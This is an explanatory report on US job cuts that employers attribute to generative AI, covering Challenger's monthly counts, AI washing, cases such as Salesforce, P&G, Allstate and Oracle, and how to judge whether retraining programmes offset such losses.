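# Job cuts attributed to generative AI, and whether retraining can offset them

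## What are an AI-attributed job cut and a retraining programme?

In 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said he had cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 after AI agents took over part of the work, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. Salesforce added, in a statement carried in TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, that it had moved hundreds of employees into other areas such as sales and professional services.

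An AI-attributed job cut is a reduction in jobs for which the employer names artificial intelligence as a reason, whether or not AI was the cause. Critics call it AI washing when an employer names AI but made the cut mainly for other reasons, such as weak sales or too much hiring a few years earlier. Since 2023 a growing number of firms have announced AI-attributed cuts among office staff, often with a promise of retraining. In a retraining programme, an employer or a public agency teaches people to do their present job with new tools or to do a different job.

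### What generative AI does in an office

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of text, code and images to produce similar material on request. Much office work consists of producing such material, including letters, summaries, spreadsheets and programs. In 2023 office workers typically typed questions into a chatbot and copied the answers into their work. Firms have since turned to agents, which are generative models connected to other software so that they can carry out tasks with many steps. A customer support agent reads a complaint, looks up the account, searches the help pages, writes a reply and passes the case to a person if it can't resolve it. By Salesforce's own count, its support agent handled 2.6 million conversations in about a year and resolved 63% of customers' questions, with satisfaction scores roughly equal to those of human staff.

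METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the task length, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours), partly because METR had few tasks that long. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

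*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models kept improving fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

Most office jobs mix both kinds of task, so researchers assess occupations task by task. An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not necessarily lead to job losses. Jacobs (2025) notes in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that employers may be unable or unwilling to automate work that a machine could handle. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) measures what agents can do in nine occupations separately from what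 people in those occupations use AI for. Exposure also does not measure how well a worker would cope with losing the job, as Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* points out.

### Four ways to shrink a workforce

A firm that needs fewer support workers can dismiss some, or invite people to go, usually by offering money to those who resign or retire early. It can also leave posts empty as people leave at their usual rate, which managers call attrition or "not backfilling". If its business is growing, it can keep its current staff and not hire the extra people it would once have needed.

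Official statistics record these kinds of job cut differently. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* for its monthly survey of US employers, a worker dismissed because the employer eliminated the position counts as a layoff or discharge. Someone who accepts a payment to resign counts as a quit, as does someone who leaves for a better job. When a worker leaves and the employer doesn't fill the post, only the departure appears, with no hire after it. A post that the firm never advertised does not appear, because the Bureau counts an opening only if the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

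US workers quit at an average rate of 2.0% a month in 2025. At that rate, a firm that stopped replacing leavers would shrink by about a fifth in a year without dismissing anybody. Benioff's 4,000 is the difference between two headcounts, not a count of dismissals. Salesforce says the support team shrank "through attrition and redeployment" and does not say how many people, if any, it dismissed.

Announced plans are even vaguer. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce, mentions Procter & Gamble's plan to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Four years of retirements and resignations could account for much of that reduction. Even a cut that has already happened may combine layoffs and resignations. *Uber cuts 10% customer service jobs in AI shift* (IANS, 2026) reports that Uber shed nearly 10% of its customer-service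 staff in July 2026 and also asked remote workers in the same division to relocate to hub offices. Anyone who resigned to avoid the move would count as a quit rather than a layoff.

The type of job cut matters for retraining because only dismissal reliably leaves an identifiable person to retrain. The employer knows who was dismissed, when and why, so it can offer a course, and a public agency can check who qualifies. Someone who took a payoff is also identifiable, but may have retired or already had another job arranged. Workers who leave through attrition go for their own reasons and may need no help. The loss falls on whoever would have filled the vacancy, and nobody knows who that is. The same is true of a post that was never created. A graduate might have filled it, but she cannot enrol as a displaced customer-support worker because she never held such a job.

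The Bureau calls people in this position displaced workers, and it includes those who "lost or left" a job because the employer closed or moved, lacked work for them or abolished the position. Someone who resigns shortly before being laid off can therefore count. The definition excludes graduates who were never hired, though they may be the more typical case. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because junior hiring slowed, not because departures rose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar slowdown in junior hiring at highly exposed firms in the UK.

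### What "retraining" can mean for one support worker

Take a woman who answers billing questions for a software company, most of which an AI agent can now answer.

If the company teaches her to check the agent's replies and take over the cases it gets wrong, that is upskilling, because she stays in the same occupation and learns new tools. If she takes a course and becomes a medical assistant, that is reskilling. If the company abolishes her post and moves her to the team that renews customers' contracts, that is redeployment, which may or may not involve much training. Salesforce (2026) describes a support engineer who made this move and had to learn to talk about pricing and revenue targets after years of technical queries. The new recruits to her team practised at length before taking on a full workload. If the company dismisses her but pays an agency to help with her CV and coach her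 for interviews, that is outplacement, which teaches her how to look for a job but adds no occupational skills. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which publishes the monthly count of job cuts, sells this service.

Firms use these terms loosely. Salesforce, for example, calls one of the four parts of its workforce plan "Reskill", but uses the word to mean giving every employee the skills to work with AI agents. This is upskilling, and it mostly reaches people who still have their jobs. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has trained tens of thousands of employees, even if the few hundred it dismissed were offered only a CV workshop.

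Public programmes vary at least as much. The United States has run them on a large scale since 1962, when Congress passed a law to retrain workers displaced by automation. Most of the federal money now goes through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which has one stream for people who have lost stable jobs and another for adults with low earnings or little work history. Jacobs describes training that ranges from classroom courses to apprenticeships, with several forms in between. Just under half of trainees nationally take classroom training, but the share ranges from 14% to 96% across states. Trainees most often move into jobs in health care and transportation, so a billing clerk who becomes a medical assistant is a fairly ordinary case.

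### Three tests of whether retraining offsets a cut

Retraining could be said to offset a job cut if the people who lost their jobs find work again, if they return to their old level of pay, or if the total number of jobs in the economy recovers. A programme can achieve one of these without the others.

Displaced workers who find new jobs often earn less than they did before. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 66.1% of people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years were working again in January 2026. Among those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49% earned at least as much as before. These figures cover displaced workers in general, most of whom did not take a retraining course.

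An example with invented numbers illustrates the point for retraining programmes. A company dismisses 1,000 support workers who each earn $50,000 a year. The table shows their position two years later with no programme and under each of two programmes.

| | In work after two years | Average pay of those in work | Average pay across all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 700 | $40,000 | $28,000 |
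| Programme A (short course, quick placement) | 800 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Programme B (long course, skilled trade) | 650 | $52,000 | $33,800 |

Programme A raises employment by 100 people but doesn't raise the pay of those who find work, who still earn $10,000 a year less than their old salaries. Programme B leaves 50 more people out of work than if there had been no programme, but it looks very successful if the evaluator measures earnings only among people with jobs. Averaged over everyone, counting the jobless as zero, earnings are slightly higher under B than under A, and both averages are far below $50,000. So it matters a lot whether a study reports earnings for all participants or only for those who found work.

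Of the 800 people who found work after programme A, 700 would have found it anyway, so the programme accounts for 100 of the jobs. Without it, 300 people would have had no job, and on this test the programme repaired a third of that harm.

Total employment is harder to judge because it depends on people outside the programme. Suppose the extra 100 workers in programme A became hospital receptionists. If the hospitals would have filled those posts anyway, 100 other applicants are now out of work instead, and the economy has gained no jobs. If the posts would have stayed empty because no one had the right certificate, employment is higher by 100. Jacobs worries that even the best-regarded American schemes, which train people for a particular industry, may change who gets the good jobs without changing how many there are. Total employment also reflects the graduate whom nobody hired. The first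 two tests miss her because she appears in no tally of displaced workers.

### Why "70% of trainees found work" proves nothing

In 2023 about 70% of participants in the core WIOA programmes had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after they left, according to Jacobs. This figure doesn't show whether the programmes helped, because it has no comparison group of similar people who did not get the training. If 60% of such a group had found work, the programmes would have raised employment by ten percentage points; if 75% had, they would have lowered it by five.

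The Bureau's 66.1% for displaced workers generally can't be used as a substitute to infer a gain of about four points. It covers people with at least three years in their old job, while many WIOA participants have hardly any work history, and the two sources record people's outcomes at different times.

Similar people are hard to find because workers do not end up in training at random. Suppose half of a group of dismissed workers are energetic job-hunters, 80% of whom will find work with or without training, and the other half are discouraged workers, 60% of whom will. If only the energetic half takes a course that teaches nothing useful, the course will still appear to have raised the share who find work by 20 percentage points. Economists call this selection. It could also make a decent course look poor, since Jacobs notes that American programmes draw disproportionately on people who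 have been homeless, have criminal records or are raising children alone.

When a retraining programme has more applicants than places, the most reliable way to measure its effect is to allocate the places by lottery. The winners and losers should then differ, on average, only in the offer of training. Where there was no lottery, researchers usually match each trainee with an untrained person of the same age, region, schooling and past pay. Matching accounts only for recorded differences, and motivation, health and family trouble mostly aren't recorded. Matched studies therefore deserve less trust than randomised ones, but they are often the only evidence available.

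Comparing pay before and after training can also mislead, because people tend to enroll just after losing a job, when their earnings are low and would usually recover somewhat without any help. Suppose the billing clerk made $50,000 in her last full year of work, $20,000 in the year she was dismissed and enrolled, and $38,000 the year after the course. The training provider could report that her pay nearly doubled. But if she would have returned to $38,000 without the course, it added nothing to her pay, and she still earns $12,000 less than she did in her old job. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the records of American trainees in the 1970s.

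The dip can also distort a comparison group. A researcher who matches the clerk on her pay in that bad year will pair her with somebody who always earns about $20,000. Her pay will then recover and exceed that person's, with or without the course. Matching on several years of earnings before the job loss reduces the problem. Following both people for long enough afterwards also helps, because a trainee who is still in class has had less time to look for work and will at first appear to be doing worse.

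## Which firms have cut office staff while citing AI, and how many jobs are involved?

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts US employers announce each month, and has recorded AI as a reason since 2023, when employers first cited it. In November 2026 employers cited AI for 20,992 of the 75,321 cuts they announced, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November they cited it for 142,393 cuts, about 21% of all cuts announced in that period, which brought the total attributed to AI since 2023 to 214,218.

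Most of those cuts are recent. Employers cited AI for about 17,000 cuts in 2023 and 2024 together, 54,836 in 2025, and 142,393 in 2026. The figures agree with what Challenger published at the time. Blumenfeld gave 71,683 for 2023 through November 2025, and adding the 142 cuts in December 2025 and the 2026 cuts gives exactly 214,218.

### What the Challenger count measures

Challenger records the reason an employer gives and does not check whether it is true. It also seems to assign each cut only one reason, since Human Resources Director adds the cuts attributed to AI to those attributed to market and economic conditions and gets 61% of November's total. Procter & Gamble (P&G) named AI among its reasons in November, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor. All of the cuts in either plan could be counted under AI, although AI was only part of the explanation. Conversely, if a company replaces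 staff with AI and calls it a restructuring, those cuts won't be counted under AI.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. AI was the leading reason for cuts in March 2026, with 15,341, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. March, May and November together make up more than half of the 2026 figure, so a few very large announcements can determine how much AI appears to affect office jobs.

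AI's share of announced cuts rose from less than 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% in 2026, partly because total cuts fell. AI-attributed cuts rose by 160%, while cuts for all reasons fell by 41%. Blumenfeld's sector figures imply that government alone produced more than half of that fall. The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 would be about 12% of the 2025 total. Employers also cited market and economic conditions more often than AI in 2026. Cameron (2026) notes in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that they had blamed these conditions for 130,531 cuts by the end of October, and they added another 25,107 in November.

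### How the cuts compare with all US layoffs

Employers don't publicly announce most dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers has recorded well over a million layoffs and discharges every month in recent years. The 142,393 cuts announced over eleven months are roughly 1% of the total at that rate, and some of them have not happened yet or never will.

New weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). That one week's total was still higher than the number of job cuts employers had attributed to AI since January.

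US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs, whom Cameron quotes, say a wave of AI-driven layoffs has not yet arrived. They expect employers to hire and dismiss few people through 2027, and AI to displace more in later years.

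Employers now cite AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they publicly announce, a large share for a reason none gave before 2023. But the workers affected by cuts attributed to AI are a small share of everyone who loses a job in America, so a retraining system built only for them would miss nearly all displaced workers.

### Why Goldman Sachs has a different total

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 15,000 more than Challenger's total through October, which was 193,226. Challenger's higher figure of 214,218 includes November.

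*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives Goldman's October figure as around 1,200, close to Challenger's 1,265. The gap must therefore come from earlier months. Goldman may have included cuts that Challenger classified as restructuring, or cuts that American companies made abroad, but neither Lichtenberg nor Wilkins explains the difference.

Both tallies leave out hiring freezes, posts that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In June 2026, Goldman's economists used a model to estimate that AI's net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries it affects. This is an estimate of jobs missing from payrolls, so it can't be added to a count of dismissals.

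They also estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. That is more than the 208,000 layoffs, but the work ends when the data centres are built. A dismissed marketing assistant would also probably have to learn a trade to get one of these jobs.

Looser counting rules produce much larger totals. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a running list on Programs.com, puts AI-related cuts in 2025 at 150,606, nearly three times Challenger's figure. It covers employers around the world and counts cuts planned over several years in the year the company announces them.

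The list also includes some doubtful cases. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting record orders from the AI boom. Duarte quotes its finance chief, Roger Dassen, as saying that ASML was making the changes "at a moment of strength". Dassen does not blame AI in that remark, so on that evidence the cuts were not attributed to AI. The list is more useful for finding cases than for estimating total job losses.

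### Procter & Gamble and Allstate in November 2026

On 19 November Luc Reynaert, P&G's chief product supply officer, told investors that the company would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Most of these are not office jobs, because product supply mainly means factories, warehouses and distribution.

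P&G did not give a headcount for the cuts, but it had earlier said that the affected areas had 52,000 employees in 35 countries (trend.at, *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen*, 2026). A cut of 20% to 30% would remove between 10,400 and 15,600 of those jobs. In *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, Sellers (2026) reaches nearly the same range by applying the percentages to the 49% of P&G's 104,000 employees who work in manufacturing. Neither estimate includes contractors.

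Challenger seems to have counted all of this plan's cuts in a single month, using a figure near the top of the range. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If P&G accounts for between 10,400 and 15,600 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, its share is about half to three-quarters. The largest monthly AI count since May would then consist mostly of factory and logistics jobs, some of them outside the United States, that P&G intends to cut over four years. Without the plan, the 2026 total would be about 127,000 to 132,000, still more than double the 2025 figure.

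Reynaert spoke to investors about automation, a broader term than AI, and tied the cuts to lower supply-chain costs. P&G also had a strong financial reason to cut costs. Sellers reports that the company expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax in its 2027 financial year, and that it wants up to $10 billion in productivity savings by 2030. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of those savings would be new efficiency and how much would only offset higher energy and freight bills. Reynaert said success depends on "a workforce with the skills to scale and optimize these technologies", and the plan includes training the remaining employees on the new tools.

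An earlier P&G plan, announced in June 2025, does concern office staff. The company said it would cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing roles over two years, about 15% of that workforce. P&G (2025) said it wanted broader roles and smaller teams, and listed "digitization and automation" among the means. It also described changes to its product range and supply chain. Whether these cuts count as AI-attributed depends on whether "automation" is taken to include AI.

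The evidence on AI is more concrete for Allstate, but the number of jobs is less certain. The insurer's AI assistant, ALLIE, now handles millions of service calls, and chief executive Thomas Wilson said in November that it would gain more abilities in early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). Hemenway (2026) reports in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* that the next product is a personal assistant that acts on customers' behalf.

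US insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, according to Challenger, which sets a rough ceiling on Allstate's cuts. That was the industry's highest monthly figure on record, slightly above the 5,459 of November 2008. Allstate's share is probably large, because cuts in its home state of Illinois also rose that month, to 7,160 from 2,058 a year earlier. But Allstate also had an ordinary financial reason to save money, since its third-quarter net income had fallen 45% after heavier catastrophe losses.

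### Cuts that clearly reached office staff

The best-known example is still Salesforce's cut of about 4,000 support jobs. Marc Benioff explained it by saying "I need less heads". The company's later cuts are easier to verify. In August 2026, Salesforce told 133 employees in California and Washington that their jobs would end on 5 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026). It was the company's fourth round of layoffs in the San Francisco Bay Area in less than a year.

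Salesforce filed official notices giving the number, locations and end date of those 133 dismissals, but these details are not on record for the 4,000. The 133 jobs were in engineering and management, so an AI agent that answers customers' questions does not explain their loss. They were less than 0.2% of a workforce of 83,334.

Amazon's cuts were much larger. According to Duarte, it cut around 14,000 corporate jobs towards the end of 2025 and another 16,000 the following January, separate from its warehouse and delivery work. Beth Galetti, a senior vice president, gave advances in AI as one reason why Amazon could run more efficiently with fewer people. Her statement is much weaker than Benioff's because it could apply to almost any department, while he named a team and a product that had taken over part of its work. It doesn't support counting all 30,000 as jobs lost to AI.

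*Oracle Signals More AI-Led Layoffs After 21,000 Job Cuts* (Puri, 2026) reports that Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, cut about 21,000 jobs in a year, or about one in eight, and ended with 141,000 employees. The company spent $1.84 billion on severance and other restructuring costs, or nearly $88,000 for each job cut.

In its annual filing with regulators, Oracle linked its job cuts to its use of AI and warned that more could follow as AI spread through its operations. A filing deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But the link to AI is Oracle's own account, and the company was increasing its spending on cloud and AI at the same time.

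In February 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie cut about 600 jobs in the departments that support its lawyers, just under 10% of those departments' staff worldwide. A spokesperson said the firm was "rethinking the ways in which we work, including through our use of AI", and that it also wanted to become more efficient and invest in other roles. AI was again one of several reasons given. The case is useful mainly because it involves ordinary office work outside the technology industry.

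The Australian software company Atlassian cut 1,600 people, a tenth of its workforce, in March 2026 and attributed the change to the "AI era". Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said the company had spared people with "transferable skills". Duarte also lists AI-related cuts of 10,000 or more at much bigger employers, including the British bank HSBC and the Indian technology-services company TCS, though the ASML entry is a reason to treat that list with caution. Two other American technology companies, Block (a payments firm) and Snap (which runs Snapchat), also announced large cuts in 2026 and cited AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

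Firms making smaller cuts sometimes specify more precisely which work is affected. Acrisure, an American insurance broker, cut 400 accounting roles in October 2025 and then 11% of its workforce in May 2026. Angi, a website for finding builders and plumbers, cut about 350 jobs in January 2026 "in light of AI-driven efficiency improvements".

Challenger's published totals don't show how many of the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI were office jobs. They sort cuts by the employer's industry and location, not by the worker's occupation, so an accountant at a food company counts under food. Technology companies lead the table for 2026 with 178,450 cuts for all reasons, which suggests a large office share. Goldman's economists see AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, most of which are office work. But one P&G plan shows that the total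 for AI cuts is not the same as the total for office cuts.

### Four kinds of stated reason

An employer that cites AI as a reason for job cuts may mean that AI already does the work, that it expects AI to do the work later, that it is moving money into AI, or that it wants people with different skills. The table groups the main cases by the reason that fits best, though several employers gave more than one.

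| Employer | When | Jobs | Office jobs? | Closest stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 2025 | About 4,000 | Yes, customer support | AI already does the work |
| Amazon | Late 2025 and January 2026 | 14,000 and 16,000 | Yes, corporate | AI lets fewer people do the work, now or later |
| Baker McKenzie | February 2026 | About 600 | Yes, business services | AI already helps with the work; different roles wanted |
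| Atlassian | March 2026 | 1,600 | Mostly | Different skills wanted |
| Oracle | Year to mid-2026 | About 21,000 | Probably most | AI in use, with more expected; heavy AI investment |
| P&G | November 2026 | Roughly 10,000 to 15,000 by 2030 | Mostly not | Automation expected to do the work |
| Allstate | November 2026 | No more than about 5,700 | Probably | AI does some of the work, with more expected |

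Outsiders can partly check a claim that AI already does the work. Salesforce publishes how many conversations its AI agent handles and how many questions it resolves, so outsiders can judge whether those numbers could account for 4,000 jobs. If they can, those jobs are unlikely to return, and support workers who lose them will probably need a new occupation. But employers can misjudge how well the software works. The Swedish payments company Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both backtracked after handing customer-service work to AI.

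Forecast job cuts are harder to check than completed ones. P&G expects automation to do the work of a fifth or more of its supply staff by 2030, so it cannot yet show that this will happen. Oracle's warning of further reductions is also a prediction. But a forecast can give workers time to prepare, which a sudden dismissal does not. If P&G told a plant planner in 2026 that her job might go by 2030, she could finish a two-year course while still drawing her salary. P&G has not publicly said which plants, countries or types of job would be affected.

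A company that cuts staff to pay for AI may not have automated their work. If it hasn't, the remaining employees have to absorb the work or the company stops doing it. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, argued in April 2026 that AI was taking "the money for those roles" whether or not it was replacing individual jobs. This is plausible given the scale of spending, as Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. Of these cases, Oracle is the most likely example because its cuts coincided with a large increase in spending on AI and cloud computing, though its filing emphasizes its internal use of AI more than that spending. If a company cut jobs to free up money, teaching the dismissed employees to use AI would not have saved their jobs.

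Job cuts made because a firm wants different skills are the most relevant to retraining. Cannon-Brookes said that Atlassian had kept people with transferable skills, implying that some of the others lost their jobs because they lacked those skills. The consulting firm Accenture has given a similar reason. In such cases the employer still has work to offer but has decided that hiring or keeping someone else is better than training the person it already employs.

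## How many of these cuts did AI cause?

US employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI. Nobody knows how many of them would have happened without AI, because Challenger's count records only the reasons employers give (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

AI caused a job cut if the job would still exist without AI. Suppose a company announces 1,000 cuts and names AI as the reason, but would have cut 700 of those jobs anyway because sales were falling. AI caused the other 300 cuts, though Challenger's count could include all 1,000. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI is a harder case, because AI is a cause of the cut even though no software has taken over the work.

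### Why employers might exaggerate AI's role

Executives regularly face questions about how they will use AI to save money, which gives them a reason to cite AI for decisions they made on other grounds. Brookings notes that a chief executive can take more pride in attributing a layoff to AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Investors may also see a layoff as a sign of efficiency if the company attributes it to AI, but as a sign of trouble if it blames weak sales.

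Some prominent people in the AI industry share this suspicion. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who said companies were 75% overstaffed and called AI the "silver bullet excuse". Both men have a stake in AI's reputation, which gives them a motive to play down the jobs it destroys. According to the review, automation may have caused some narrow layoffs, but others look like attempts to free up cash for AI investment or to undo pandemic over-hiring.

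Interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund growth that pays off years later. This particularly hurts technology firms, which employ many people in jobs highly exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet, cited by Brookings, found that job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But rates explain that early slump better than the recent cuts, because they peaked well before 2026, when most of the AI-attributed cuts came.

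### Why employers might understate it

A company that says software has replaced its staff risks angering customers, unions and the employees it still needs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work (cited in Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*).

Challenger's count leaves out unfilled posts, which are probably a bigger gap in the record. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring.

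With enough information, an outsider could tell whether a company is exaggerating or hiding AI's role in its job cuts. A company that is exaggerating, or AI washing, will often have weak sales or a payroll that grew too fast a few years ago, and little AI in use in the department it cut. If a company is hiding AI's role, software will be doing much of the work, output will hold steady with fewer people, and the announcement will mention only restructuring. It would also help to know whether the company later recruited for the same jobs, and whether similar companies without AI made similar cuts. Most of this information is in private company records, though Salesforce publishes some of it.

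### New York's question on layoff notices

Some states have started asking employers directly whether their layoffs are related to AI. Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) acts require employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff. New York generally requires 90 days' notice when an employer lays off at least 250 full-time staff within 30 days, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site's workforce (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

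Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, filed notices over roughly the next year, and none ticked it, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). National Law Review concludes that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses are not reporting it.

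Employers cited AI for just under 5% of the job cuts they announced nationally in the first eleven months of 2025. At that rate, about eight of the 160 New York companies would have ticked the box, but none did. The comparison is rough, because a few large employers account for much of the national figure. Amazon is the most obvious mismatch, since it had publicly linked its corporate cuts to AI. Its two accounts are compatible if AI caused none of its New York cuts, or if the company thinks the question applies only when a particular system replaces particular workers. Having to name the technology encourages that narrow reading. The unticked boxes therefore do little to show that AI caused no job losses, and they are fairly good evidence that a tick-box won't reveal how many it caused.

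Other states have followed. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 30 September 2026 requiring extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law does not change California's size thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) counts three states with AI disclosure rules for layoffs by December. In New York, a bill introduced in January, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would add the AI question to the layoff-notice law itself.

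None of these rules covers jobs that employers leave unfilled. A separate New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, might cover them. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) says both houses approved the bill in June, and that businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

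### What employers tell central banks

Employers have less reason to distort their answers in a central bank survey that publishes only totals. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports the results of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's August 2026 survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Among service firms, 61% used AI, up from 40% a year earlier. Of those firms using AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, compared with 1% in the 2025 survey. About 15% had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, while 13% had hired more people to help them use it. Just over a third had retrained staff.

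These are shares of firms, not of jobs, so a bank that dismissed thousands would count once. AI use within firms was also still limited, with only 17% of workers using it at the median service firm that had adopted it.

Firms may have expected more layoffs than they made. In the 2025 survey, 13% of service firms expected AI-related layoffs within six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). The 4% figure covers the six months after that forecast period ended, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

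*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected their firm's headcount over the past three years. The executives chose from broad bands, such as a fall of less than 5% or of more than 5%, and the researchers assigned a number to each band to calculate averages. By this estimate, AI reduced headcount by an average of 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in the UK, and raised it slightly in Germany and Australia.

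A fall of 0.09% across the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States would come to about 120,000 jobs. Employers had publicly attributed 71,683 cuts to AI by November 2025, so an effect almost too small for a survey to detect could account for all of them. The estimate of 120,000 is crude, though, and unlike Challenger's count of announced cuts, it is a net figure that can include people firms never hired.

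The same executives expected a larger effect over the next three years. On average, they thought AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7%, and by 1.2% in the United States. Answers from some of the UK executives who expected a fall suggest that about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people.

Other surveys suggest a much larger effect. Martins (2026), in *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*, reports that 54% of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries told BSI, the British standards body, that AI was helping reduce headcount, up from 41% a year earlier. Some of the difference from the central-bank results may reflect real change during 2026. But a leader could agree with BSI's statement because of one unfilled post, whereas Yotzov and colleagues asked for the size of the effect. Two-fifths of the leaders BSI surveyed also felt pressure from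 senior management to adopt AI, which could encourage them to report results.

### What payrolls and official records show

Surveys depend on what executives know and are willing to admit. Payroll records avoid that problem, though they don't reveal why a job disappeared.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in the data grew by about 6%. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, so office work did not collapse overall.

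Young workers fared much worse. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, 89 remained at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

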